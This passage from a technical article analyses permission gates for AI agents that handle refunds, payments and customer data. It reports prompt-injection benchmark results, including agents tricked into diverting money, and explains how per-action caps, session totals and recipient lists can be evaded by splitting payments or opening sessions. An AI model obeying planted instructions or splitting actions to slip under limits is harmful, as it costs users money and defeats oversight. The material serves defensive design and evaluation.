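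Deny-by-default might not have stopped these calls. It would have blocked the address changes if nobody had written a rule permitting that tool, but a rule permitting refunds without restricting their destination would still have let the refunds through.

### Attacks on a simulated bank account

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page for each setting. The banking page became three rules:

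- The agent may send money only to someone the user has named or someone in the account's transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may not change anything unless the user has asked for a change.

The test combined 16 ordinary tasks with 9 attack goals and ran each combination twice, which made 288 pairs. Attacks succeeded in 134 pairs (46.5%) without the gate and in none with it. The agent still attempted the attacker's action in 122 pairs with the gate in place, and the gate blocked it every time, so the improvement didn't come from the model being more cautious.

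The third rule covers all five banking tools that can change anything, so the default affected little beyond which information the agent could read. This helps explain how an allow-by-default gate could stop every attack.

With no attack present, task success fell from 38 of 48 runs (79.2%) to 34 (70.8%). With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. It is also a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because the gate refused only three times in those runs. Two refusals blocked a legitimate bill payment, and the third stopped the agent from mistakenly sending a refund to the user's own account. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

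The 70.8% may be slightly too favourable. The banking policy first required a separate confirmation, which AgentDojo's simulated users can't give. Yu and colleagues removed this requirement after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, though they did not look at the attacked runs. They also work for a company that has not released the software, but they have published the rules, the scores and some of the logs.

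### A refused bill and a diverted payment

In the refused task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The gate refuses the payment because the account number appears only in that file, so the user has not named the recipient. In the attacked version, the file contains planted instructions with the attacker's account number, and the gate refuses that payment too. The rule cannot distinguish the two numbers because both come from a document the agent has read.

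The gate also let through payments that the user had not requested. In 8 of the 288 attacked pairs, planted instructions led the agent to send money to someone in the transaction history, for a total of $710. The first rule permits payments to known payees, and the software behind the third rule treats any such payment as one the user requested.

These payments don't count as attack successes because they did not achieve the attacker's goal, but the user still lost the money. The problem was worse with another model, Llama-3.3-70B, which also had a 0% attack success rate but made such payments in 11 of 140 pairs, for a total of $41,250. It sent $40,000 of this in four $10,000 payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

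Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested one.

### Wrongful refusals under allow-by-default

The cost of the gate varied widely across AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Task success, no gate | Task success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
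| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

*Task success is for runs with no attack.*

An allow-by-default policy can evidently refuse most of an agent's legitimate work if its forbid rules are broad enough. In workplace chat, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted. The link comes from the colleague's message, so the gate blocks it as it would a link from an attacker. The same rule blocks less legitimate work in banking because users usually name the payee or have paid them before.

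An earlier set of office rules failed in the opposite way. One condition checked for an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument is called "recipients", so the rule never blocked an email. Other office tools also lacked a "recipient" argument, and in all, five of the set's six rule-tool pairings never took effect. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, about as often as with no gate, and task success was unchanged at 87.5%. As with a misspelled tool name in a forbid rule, nothing in the agent's ordinary work would have alerted the company.

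Yu and colleagues found their most striking wrongful refusals in a telecoms policy that requires staff to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when the agent should send them. The rule passed all the structural checks. Before putting it into use, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and found that it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had succeeded. A forbid rule like this blocks the same requests whether the default is to allow or to deny.

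A less obvious mistake remained in the airline rules. Under the policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights but can upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and Yu and colleagues confirmed four wrongful refusals of cabin upgrades. Their hand-written rules had matched the gate on all 228 refusals in the replayed airline conversations because they contained the same mistake.

### Progent and a new policy for each task

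*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a deny-by-default system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the task needs before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes permitting the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. A solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the change needs approval, while changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the policy blocks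 the attempt by default.

In a test by Shi and colleagues with GPT-4o as the agent's model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every expansion of the policy was approved. They had also permitted non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance, so denying by default mainly affected tool calls that changed something.

The researchers then varied how the system handled proposed expansions of the policy. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate was 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and having a person review the first policy and each expansion brought it to 0%. These settings changed who could add permit rules, but the system blocked unmatched calls by default in every case.

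### AgentCap and single-use authority

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent no lasting authority. The agent requests permission for each call and states a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks seven conditions, such as whether the tool is in its catalogue, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether values such as a payee's account number come from a trusted source. If all seven are met, the engine issues a signed token for that action. Under the example rule for sending money, the agent must check the balance first, and the token works once and expires after 30 seconds.

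Suresh and Gao ran all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacked versions.

| Model | Attack success | Task success under attack | Loss of task success with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0.0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | 7.2 points |

With no attack, GPT-4o completed three fewer tasks and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so differences this small may not be reliable. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, ordinary task success fell by 11.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5.4.

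AgentCap refuses calls to any tool missing from its catalogue, because the engine can't issue a token for it. But Suresh and Gao listed every benchmark tool in their policies, so the tests never exercised this default, and all the refusals they measured came from the other conditions. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect an argument the attacker had chosen, or because the field containing the attacker's value hadn't been labelled untrusted. The policy permitted these calls, so deny-by-default didn't stop them.

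One wrongful refusal can also lead to others. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% whenever the engine refuses a call. The example rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. One refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and by the paper's formula the agent would need 79 normal actions to recover. If a mistake in the rules blocked one legitimate payment, the agent could be unable to send money for the rest of the day.

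### Other researchers' tests of Progent

Progent reduced ordinary task success more when its competitors tested it. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier version of the Progent paper reported a fall from 79.4% to 76.3%. Suresh and Gao, using GPT-4o, measured 68.0% with Progent and about 81% with no defence. They found that the generated policies often restricted arguments to values the language model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values.

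When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma-4-26B, ordinary task success fell from 79.2% to 62.5% and attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Each team had an interest in its own system doing better, and the smaller model may have written worse policies. The 8.3-point difference in ordinary task success between Progent and NOMOS could also be due to chance.

Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent, 12 occurred in two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Progent had to permit a payment, but without an account number in the request it could not restrict the recipient, so it allowed payments to the attacker. NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker in these tasks, though in one of them it also refused the legitimate payment. Although Progent denies by default and NOMOS allows by default, NOMOS stopped more of these attacks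 because it had the stricter rule about recipients.

### The missing experiment

*AgentBouncer* (2026) suggests how much a few unlisted actions can matter, although it concerns coding agents rather than payment agents. The system checks an agent's system calls, or requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. Prepared rules and stored decisions settle almost all of them. A language model decides the rest, on average 7.8 of 28,167 decisions per task. When the researchers removed that model and kept only the fixed policy, task success fell from 72.9% to 8.2%. In about a fifth of the runs, the agent stopped making tool calls after repeatedly failing to complete harmless actions.

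This experiment compares a fixed policy with one that can consult a model. It doesn't show what would have happened if the system had allowed the unlisted calls.

| System | A call that no rule covers | Did the tests include such calls? |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Runs | Yes, including changes that broke the written policy |
| Progent | Refused | Yes, including attackers' calls to tools the task didn't need |
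| AgentCap | Refused | Not for missing tools, because the policies listed them all |
| AgentBouncer | A language model decides | Yes, about eight per task |

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the default. NOMOS, Progent and AgentCap differ in their defaults, but also in their rules, in who or what writes those rules, and often in the agent's model, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the default.

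Reversing the default in one of these systems would not be a fair test either. NOMOS has no permit rules, so under deny-by-default it would refuse every call. The policy in Progent's email example has only permit rules, so under allow-by-default it would block nothing.

A better experiment would start with an allowlist and a denylist that give the same decision on every existing tool. Researchers would then add tools that neither list mentions and give the agent both honest tasks and attacks that involve them. The mix of new tools would need to roughly match what companies actually add, because deny-by-default would look good if the tools exported customer records and bad if they froze stolen cards.

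## Limits by amount of money

The banking rules that Yu and colleagues tested did not limit the size of payments. A $500 cap would have stopped one agent from making four unrequested payments of $10,000.

A larger payment usually means a larger loss if it is wrong, and a policy engine can compare amounts exactly. A company can therefore let an agent make small payments freely and put more checks on large ones.

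### A refund policy in four tiers

Suppose the online retailer replaces its single $500 cap with four tiers.

| Refund | Treatment | What the policy engine needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | Runs | The customer's identity and the amount |
| Over $50, up to $500 | Runs if the order is verified | The retailer's record of the order |
| Over $500, up to $5,000 | Waits for approval | Whether staff have approved this refund |
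| Over $5,000 | Refused | The amount |

An order counts as verified if it appears in the retailer's records, it belongs to the logged-in customer, and the customer paid at least the refund amount. The application looks up these facts itself instead of taking them from the model. Under this policy, the $120 refund for the headphones still goes through. The $620 refund for the television, which the old cap blocked, now goes to a member of staff.

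Three permit rules cover the first three tiers. The $5,000 ceiling should be a forbid rule, so that no later permit rule can raise it. Under allow-by-default, the retailer would need forbid rules for the other tiers too, such as one against refunds over $50 on unverified orders.

The break-even formula can help the retailer choose the amounts. If a thief keeps the whole refund, the loss L equals the amount refunded. If a wrongful refusal costs $12, refusing is cheaper than permitting when the chance of fraud is above 19% for a $50 refund, 2.3% for a $500 refund, and 0.24% for a $5,000 refund.

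The same method gives a threshold for approval. If a review costs $4 and catches nine fraudulent refunds in ten, reviewing a refund of amount A with a chance q of fraud saves 0.9qA on average. The review pays for itself when

A > 4 / (0.9q).

If 0.9% of refunds are fraudulent, the retailer could leave refunds up to $494 unreviewed, which is close to the policy's $500 threshold. If only 0.2% are fraudulent, that amount rises to about $2,200.

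At 0.9%, refusing a refund of more than about $8,800 is cheaper than reviewing it. The retailer might still prefer the lower ceiling of $5,000 to guard against rare large losses. The ceiling applies only to the agent, so staff can still issue a $6,000 refund.

These calculations assume that fraud is equally common at every amount. Thieves who discover the thresholds will ask for $499, so the retailer should measure fraud separately in each tier and look closely at refunds just below a threshold.

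### Ten refunds of $400

A per-action cap limits each refund but not their total. A single refund of $4,000 would need approval, but ten refunds of $400 would run without it if the orders are verified, because each is below $500. The lowest tier has the same weakness, since a thousand refunds of $50 cost $50,000.

An agent can split a payment into amounts below the limit even when no one is trying to steal. If it needs approval for a $620 refund, it may try $500 and then $120. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total.

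People also split transactions that exceed a limit. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup describes a 2018 order to buy 3,516,027 shares for a client and sell the same number. The purchase exceeded the stock exchange's €20 million limit per order, so staff split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. Only the first reached the closing auction in time, and the matching sale didn't reach it at all. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The staff had a legitimate reason to split the order, and the exchange's limit did not restrict how much they could buy in total.

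For refunds, the retailer can tie the limit to the purchase. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a policy that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. The retailer can then calculate the most its agent could refund, whatever instructions an attacker plants.

A limit of one refund per order would block an honest customer who returns a shirt on Monday and shoes from the same order on Friday. The retailer could instead keep a refundable balance for each order, which starts at the purchase price and falls with every refund. Both limits cap the total refunded at the purchase price.

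A known maximum can still be too high. If the retailer sold $2 million of goods in the past 90 days, an agent under attack could refund all of it without breaking Brooker's rule. The retailer also needs a cumulative limit, which caps the total amount refunded within a period.

### A running total in Dogwood

Standard Cedar can't add up earlier refunds. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules about what an agent has already done. This rule adapts an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* to the retailer's refunds:

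```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    (sum r for (r: Long), (k: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: r } && tp(k)
      )
    )) == spent && spent >= 3000
  )
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of the refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one. If the total is $3,000 or more, it forbids the current refund.

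With this rule in place, the first seven refunds of $400 go through and bring the total to $2,800. The eighth would bring it to $3,200, so the engine refuses it. The engine would also refuse a refund that brought the total to exactly $3,000, because the rule applies once the total reaches the limit.

The length of the window matters as much as the limit. AWS's version counts only the previous five minutes, so the agent could refund $2,800 every five minutes, or $33,600 in an hour.

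The word "request" in the rule prevents a failure that InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes. An agent can make several calls at once, so three transfers of $2,000 might arrive before any has finished. A $5,000 cap on the total of completed transfers would allow all three because that total is still zero, while a cap on the total requested would refuse the third.

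A policy that counts requests must specify whether refused requests count. Suppose that after the refused eighth refund, the agent tries to refund $100 for another item. If the refused attempt doesn't count, the total is $2,900 and the refund runs. If it does, the total is $3,300 and the engine refuses the refund. When refused requests count, an agent that keeps retrying could use up the customer's daily allowance without paying her anything.

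AWS's documents conflict on which attempts count as request events. The guide to writing temporal policies describes a request event as a record of an authorised request, while *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also counts refused and failed attempts. A company should test which definition applies before it relies on a total.

### Permit rules that defeat a cap

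AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows what can go wrong when a cap isn't a forbid rule. It describes a private bank whose agent may trade no more than $60,000 in a session and needs an adviser's approval for any trade over $25,000. In the published example, both limits are permit rules, and there are no forbid rules.

In Dogwood, as in Cedar, one matching permit rule is enough to allow an action. If the agent has already traded $50,000 and proposes another $20,000, the trade shouldn't match the rule for the $60,000 limit. But it matches the rule that allows trades below $25,000 without approval, so it runs.

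The published $60,000 rule also mistakenly totals an amount from requests for market prices, so trades don't count towards the limit. Cedar's automated analysis tools might have exposed the conflict between the two permit rules, but InfoQ reports that they don't support Dogwood's conditions about earlier actions.

An approval rule can have a similar gap. In one of AWS's examples for a retail bank, the agent may refund more than $500 only if a supervisor approved a refund of that charge within the past 30 minutes. The approval request includes the charge number but not the refund amount. A supervisor who means to approve one $600 refund could therefore be approving a $2,400 refund or two $600 refunds.

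The retailer's third tier should match each approval to the order and the exact amount, and let it be used only once. Dogwood can express the single-use rule by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval. It can't require approval from two different people, because it counts events, not people.

### Twenty sessions and twenty accounts

Dogwood keeps a separate total for each session, which is a series of calls with the same session ID. The caller supplies the ID, and each new session starts at zero. A thief who can open 20 sessions could therefore take $2,800 in each without exceeding the $3,000 limit, for a total of $56,000.

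AWS warns that this kind of limit "is not a security control against a determined caller". It also says that Dogwood can't express a daily limit across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the session ID. The retailer's application sends it, not the model, but if the application starts a new session for every chat, a thief can reset the total by opening another one. The application could instead derive the ID from the customer's login, so that all her chats share one total. But the engine can authorise only one request at a time in each session, so AWS recommends keeping sessions narrow.

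Totals can also restart when someone adds or updates a rule about earlier actions, because, according to AWS, this ends the engine's active sessions. An agent that has already refunded $2,800 can then start a new session and refund another $2,800. The longest window Dogwood supports is 24 hours, so a customer who receives $2,800 every day could collect $84,000 in 30 days.

A thief with 20 stolen passwords would also get around the shared session ID, because AWS combines the ID with the user's identity and keeps a separate history for each user. The table shows how much a thief could take in $400 refunds under a $3,000 limit, depending on what the total covers.

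| The total covers | One account, 20 sessions | 20 accounts, one session each |
|---|---|---|
| One session | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| One customer | $2,800 | $56,000 |
| All customers | $2,800 | $2,800 |

A daily limit on total refunds to all customers stops both thieves, but honest customers' refunds also count toward it. If the average refund is $120, a $3,000 limit would be used up after about 25 refunds. A retailer that refunds $12,000 on a busy day might set the limit at $20,000 and keep a lower one for each customer. A thief could still use up the $20,000 and leave honest customers waiting, but the retailer would know the most it could lose in a day.

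The retailer can keep these wider totals in its payment records, which also include refunds that staff issue. Before sending a refund, the software should check the total and reserve the new amount in a single step. Otherwise, two refunds that arrive together could both pass because the total doesn't yet include either one. If a refund fails, the software should release the reservation.

### Rate limits and cool-downs

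A rate limit caps the number of actions within a period, whatever their value. One of AWS's Dogwood examples blocks a fourth transfer within five minutes, and another blocks a fourth refund attempt on the same account within an hour. These limits also apply to one session at a time.

AWS's gateway has a separate rate-limit feature that can work across sessions. *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that companies can base these limits on the caller's identity and block a caller completely by setting the rate to zero. The limits count requests, model usage and open connections per second or per minute, but not money. An agent limited to one refund a minute, each for up to $500, can still pay out $720,000 in a day. Rate limits are more useful for stopping an agent that repeats the same call in a loop.

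A cool-down period is a minimum wait between actions. AWS gives a rule that forbids a transfer within one minute of the last completed one. The rule has to check for completed transfers, not requested ones, because the current transfer is itself a request and would always be blocked.

Starting a cool-down only after a transfer is completed brings back the problem of simultaneous calls. If three transfers arrive before any has finished, the rule allows all three. A company that uses a cool-down should therefore add a limit that counts requests.

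Dogwood can't check far enough into the past to enforce a three-day delay on a new payout account, so the application would have to store the date of the customer's request and include it in the data the policy engine checks.

### Lists of permitted recipients

A recipient list limits where money can go. A retailer can restrict refunds to the original payment card, and a company that pays invoices can restrict payments to approved suppliers. These restrictions may protect more money than a low cap, because a thief who has only a customer's password gains little from a refund to the customer's card.

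The protection depends on who can add a recipient. One of AWS's rules permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier in the session. This blocks transfers to account numbers that the model made up or got wrong. But another rule lets the agent look up any customer's account, so a thief could plant instructions that get the agent to look up the thief's account and send money there. The retailer should take the permitted account from the logged-in customer's record, and treat any change to that record as seriously as a payment.

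| Limit | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap | The amount of one refund | Many refunds below the cap |
| Cumulative limit | The total within a period | New sessions, accounts or periods |
| Rate limit | The number of refunds within a period | A few large refunds |
| Cool-down | The time between refunds | Refunds that arrive together |
| Recipient list | Where the money goes | A thief's account on the list |

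### European thresholds tied to fraud rates

The retailer's thresholds depend on its fraud rate, which changes. European payment law has a way of adjusting to this. Online payments in the EU usually require strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves her identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code on her phone. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip this step for a payment it assesses as low-risk, provided that its fraud rate is low enough. The regulation set these maximum rates when the EU adopted it:

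| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type. A provider whose rate stays too high for two quarters in a row loses the exemption at that level. No provider can use the exemption for payments above €500.

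These limits tighten faster than the amounts grow. A €500 card payment is five times as large as a €100 one, but the regulation requires a fraud rate 13 times lower. At the maximum rates, the average loss is about 13 cents on a €100 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment.

A separate exemption for small payments includes a cumulative limit. A customer can make online payments of up to €30 each without strong authentication until they total €100 or she has made five, depending on which limit her provider applies. The running total or count resets only when she completes strong authentication, not when she opens a new session.

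The regulation covers payments by customers, not refunds by retailers, but the retailer could adopt the same method. It might raise its approval threshold from $500 to $750 after two quarters with little fraud, and lower it again if fraud increases. Companies that must comply with the regulation should check the current figures, since the European Commission proposed in 2023 to replace the underlying payments law.

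### Spending limits that the customer signs

The retailer's limits protect the retailer from its own agent. A shopper who sends an agent to buy something also needs a limit on what it can spend, and the seller needs proof that she authorised the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to meet these needs with mandates, which are statements the shopper signs digitally. A mandate can set conditions for a purchase the agent will make later, such as a maximum price, or record her approval of an exact basket and price.

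Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme for agent payments in April 2025. Visa said its programme would let consumers set spending limits and conditions for an agent.

AP2 was not yet in wide use in early 2026. *SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026) describes it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. *SoK* rates the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, as the most mature of the agent-payment protocols it reviews. The protocol supports single charges and sessions in which an agent pays as it goes from money held in escrow.

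Money in escrow can act as a cumulative limit. If a user sets aside $50, the agent can't spend more than that in the session, even if it makes thousands of small payments. The user still needs a limit on how often the agent can open a session and set aside another $50.

A signed mandate can also allow splitting, in which an agent makes several purchases that are each within the limit but together exceed it. An agent with permission to buy "running shoes for up to $120" could buy ten pairs for $1,200 unless the mandate limits the number of purchases or the total. The signature proves that the user agreed to the terms, but not that she considered repeated purchases.

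### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made a typing mistake that tested several of these limits at once. A trading algorithm, not an AI agent, carried out the order, but the case shows what can happen when automated software receives a wrong amount.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error by a trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

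The trader then checked a box that normally showed the value of the order. A price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the box showed −58,000,000. That looked like the expected number, and the trader went ahead.

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and soft blocks, which a trader could.

| What the limit measured | Hard block | Soft block |
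|---|---|---|
| Value of one order in the basket | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | None listed |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | None on this route | 30% |
| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |

The order produced 711 warnings in a single window, which showed only 18 lines at a time. The PRA counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks. The FCA reports that hard blocks stopped 58 orders, so some orders probably exceeded both the value limit and the share limit. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

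The two regulators give different figures for what happened next because they measure at different points. The PRA describes $196 billion of orders in Citigroup's electronic trading system. An FCA summary gives the $189 billion that reached the algorithm after the trading system rejected another seven orders, worth $7 billion.

The algorithm divided the orders into small pieces to sell during the day. While it was selling, other controls suspended $163 billion of the orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

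This was the splitting problem, although nobody had tried to evade a limit. A cap of $2 billion on each order let through $196 billion because the basket contained hundreds of orders. Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a block in 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London.

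After the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London and lowered the cap on each order to $250 million. The lower cap alone wouldn't have been enough, since 349 orders of $250 million come to $87 billion. The $4 billion block is also a loose limit for a trader who wants to sell $58 million, since an extra zero would produce a basket of only $580 million.

A limit relative to normal activity can catch mistakes that a fixed amount misses. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading, but not on the route this basket took to the market. According to the FCA, the same block on that route would have cancelled every order in the basket. The retailer could similarly compare each refund with what the customer paid.

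The soft block on the whole basket failed partly because the price feed was down, so the block couldn't calculate the total. Its warning showed only that the value was unavailable, and the trader could still proceed. The retailer's policy should be to refuse a refund, or hold it for staff, when the system can't calculate the running total.

A soft block would be even weaker against an AI agent that could dismiss the warning with another tool call. The retailer's $500 threshold works as a hard block on the agent because only a member of staff can approve the refund.

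Someone also has to control changes to the limits. Citigroup had a safeguard that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the setting until after the incident. The PRA also found that traders had changed a maximum order value in another system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank's policy required.

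## Limits by sensitivity of customer data

The retailer's refund limits would not stop an agent from exporting the whole customer database or giving a customer's home address to a stranger, because neither action moves money. The retailer needs a second set of tiers, based on the type of data and what the agent does with it.

### Label, operation and purpose

A sensitivity label marks data as public, internal, confidential or restricted. The label alone isn't enough to decide whether to allow a tool call, because the same home address is harmless on a parcel but dangerous if a violent former partner gets it. The decision also has to depend on whether the agent needs the address for its task and on what it would do with it, such as read it, combine it with other data, change it, disclose it or export it along with thousands of others.

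| Data | Label | Operation | Purpose | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Internal | Read, and disclose to the customer | Answering her question | Runs |
| Home address | Confidential | Read | Delivery or return | Runs if she has an open order or return |
| Home address | Confidential | Disclose to anyone else | Any | Waits for approval |
| Full card number | Restricted | Any | Any | Refused |
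| All customer records | Restricted | Export | Any | Refused |

These limits apply only to the agent. Staff can still export records for an audit, and the payment system still uses full card numbers. The agent needs only the last four digits of a card number to tell a customer which card will receive her refund.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to check. Planted instructions can make the model output a false purpose, so the retailer's records are better evidence. An open return, for example, shows that the agent has a reason to read the customer's address.

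Another approach is to choose the data before the agent starts. Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a framework in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and creates a short-lived agent for each task. A data minimizer gives the short-lived agent only what the task needs. If a further disclosure looks unjustified, the system can ask the user for a reason before releasing the data. For a refund, the short-lived agent might receive the order, the amount and four digits of the card number, but not the date of birth. The data minimizer adjusts its policy based on the results of earlier tasks, so it can choose wrongly. The framework also has a firewall with fixed rules for messages to and from outside services.

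### Counting records instead of dollars

The retailer would protect customers poorly if it copied its refund tiers by letting the agent disclose up to 50 records freely, requiring approval for up to 5,000 and refusing anything larger.

Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so Povey's method of permitting first and auditing later doesn't work here. Data that an agent reads and then discards has not left the company, so the company can often let an agent read data that the agent may not disclose.

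Harm isn't proportional to the number of records exposed. A cap of 50 records would block a list of 10,000 order numbers and delivery dates, which may be almost useless to a thief, but allow a single address, which can put someone in danger.

A cumulative limit on data should count how many different customers the agent has looked up and how much it has learned about each. Ten refunds of $400 cost $4,000, but giving the same person the same address ten times does about as much harm as giving it once. Disclosing ten facts about one customer may do more harm than disclosing one fact about each of ten customers. A customer-service agent helping a logged-in customer usually needs only that customer's records, so the retailer can limit the agent to one customer and enforce the limit with that customer's login token.

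### Harmless fields that identify a person together

Suppose a marketing agent may see each customer's postcode, sex and date of birth, but not her name. Each field alone fits many people. If 20,000 people live in the postcode area and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of sex and birth date. The chance that none of the other 19,999 residents shares a given person's combination is

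(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 71%.

About seven in ten residents would therefore have a unique combination, and anyone with a list of names with the same three fields could identify them. Real birth dates are less evenly spread, which would lower the figure somewhat. If the agent saw the year of birth instead of the full date, there would be 160 combinations, each shared by about 125 people.

Card numbers have a similar weakness. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security requirements for organisations that handle card payments. It lets a company store a card number as a hash, which is a code computed from the number that can't be reversed, or truncate the number by deleting some of its digits. Either method hides the number on its own, but someone who has both the hash and the truncated version of the same number may be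 able to work out the full number.

If a thief knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, the six missing digits leave 1,000,000 possibilities. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, which rules out all but 100,000 of them. The thief can hash each of these and look for a match with the stored hash. At a million hashes a second, this takes a tenth of a second.

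PCI DSS describes reconstructing a card number from its truncated and hashed versions as "relatively trivial" and requires controls that stop anyone from correlating the two. Since 31 March 2025 it has also required companies that use hashes to make stored card numbers unreadable to compute them with a secret key, so that a thief who doesn't have the key can't test guesses.

A policy that gives combined data the highest label of any of its parts would miss both dangers, because every part might be labelled "internal". The retailer could write a forbid rule for each dangerous combination, but 20 fields make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Permitting whole sets of fields for a purpose is easier. For example, an agent that answers delivery questions could have a tool that returns the order status, the courier and the expected date. Deny-by-default blocks any tool that returns more unless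 a permit rule covers it. But the retailer has to build the narrower tool, because a policy engine that only allows or denies calls can't remove fields from a profile.

### Data that nobody has labelled

An agent can read an unlabelled file if the rule permits anything not labelled "confidential" or "restricted", but not if the rule permits only files labelled "public" or "internal". As with the AWS rule that blocked only results marked "high", a company can therefore deny by default and still treat unlabelled data as open.

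Suppose the retailer adds a delivery-notes field to its customer profiles and nobody labels it. Most customers write "leave it with the neighbour", but some write the code to their front gate. If unlabelled data is open, the agent may disclose the codes. If unlabelled data is restricted, the agent can't see any of the notes, and customers will soon complain about parcels left in the rain.

Restricting unlabelled data is safer, but it is practical only if most data has a label. If a retailer has labelled only 40 of its 400 fields, its agent could read almost nothing. Staff under pressure to fix this might label everything else "internal" in an afternoon, which would give the agent access to unreviewed data, just as an open default does. It would be more workable for each new field to inherit its table's label, so the delivery notes would start as confidential because customer profiles are.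 A summary the agent writes should have at least the highest label of any data it used.

Both defaults fail when data has the wrong sensitivity label. A customer might type her card number into an order comment labelled "internal", where the agent could read it. If the agent copies the comment into a tool call, the number might also reach the policy engine's log. The PCI Security Standards Council requires stored card numbers to be unreadable, including in backups and audit logs, so the retailer would have to remove them before logging a call.

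### Harm spread over several permitted steps

Suppose the policy permits the retailer's agent to read a supplier's email, look up a customer's record and reply to the supplier. If the email contains planted instructions to send back the customer's details, the agent's reply leaks them. As with the address change and the replacement parcel, checking each access separately does not show how the steps are connected.

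*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a system that tracks these connections. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, a policy engine checks the rules against this record. One rule covers the supplier's email:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
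```

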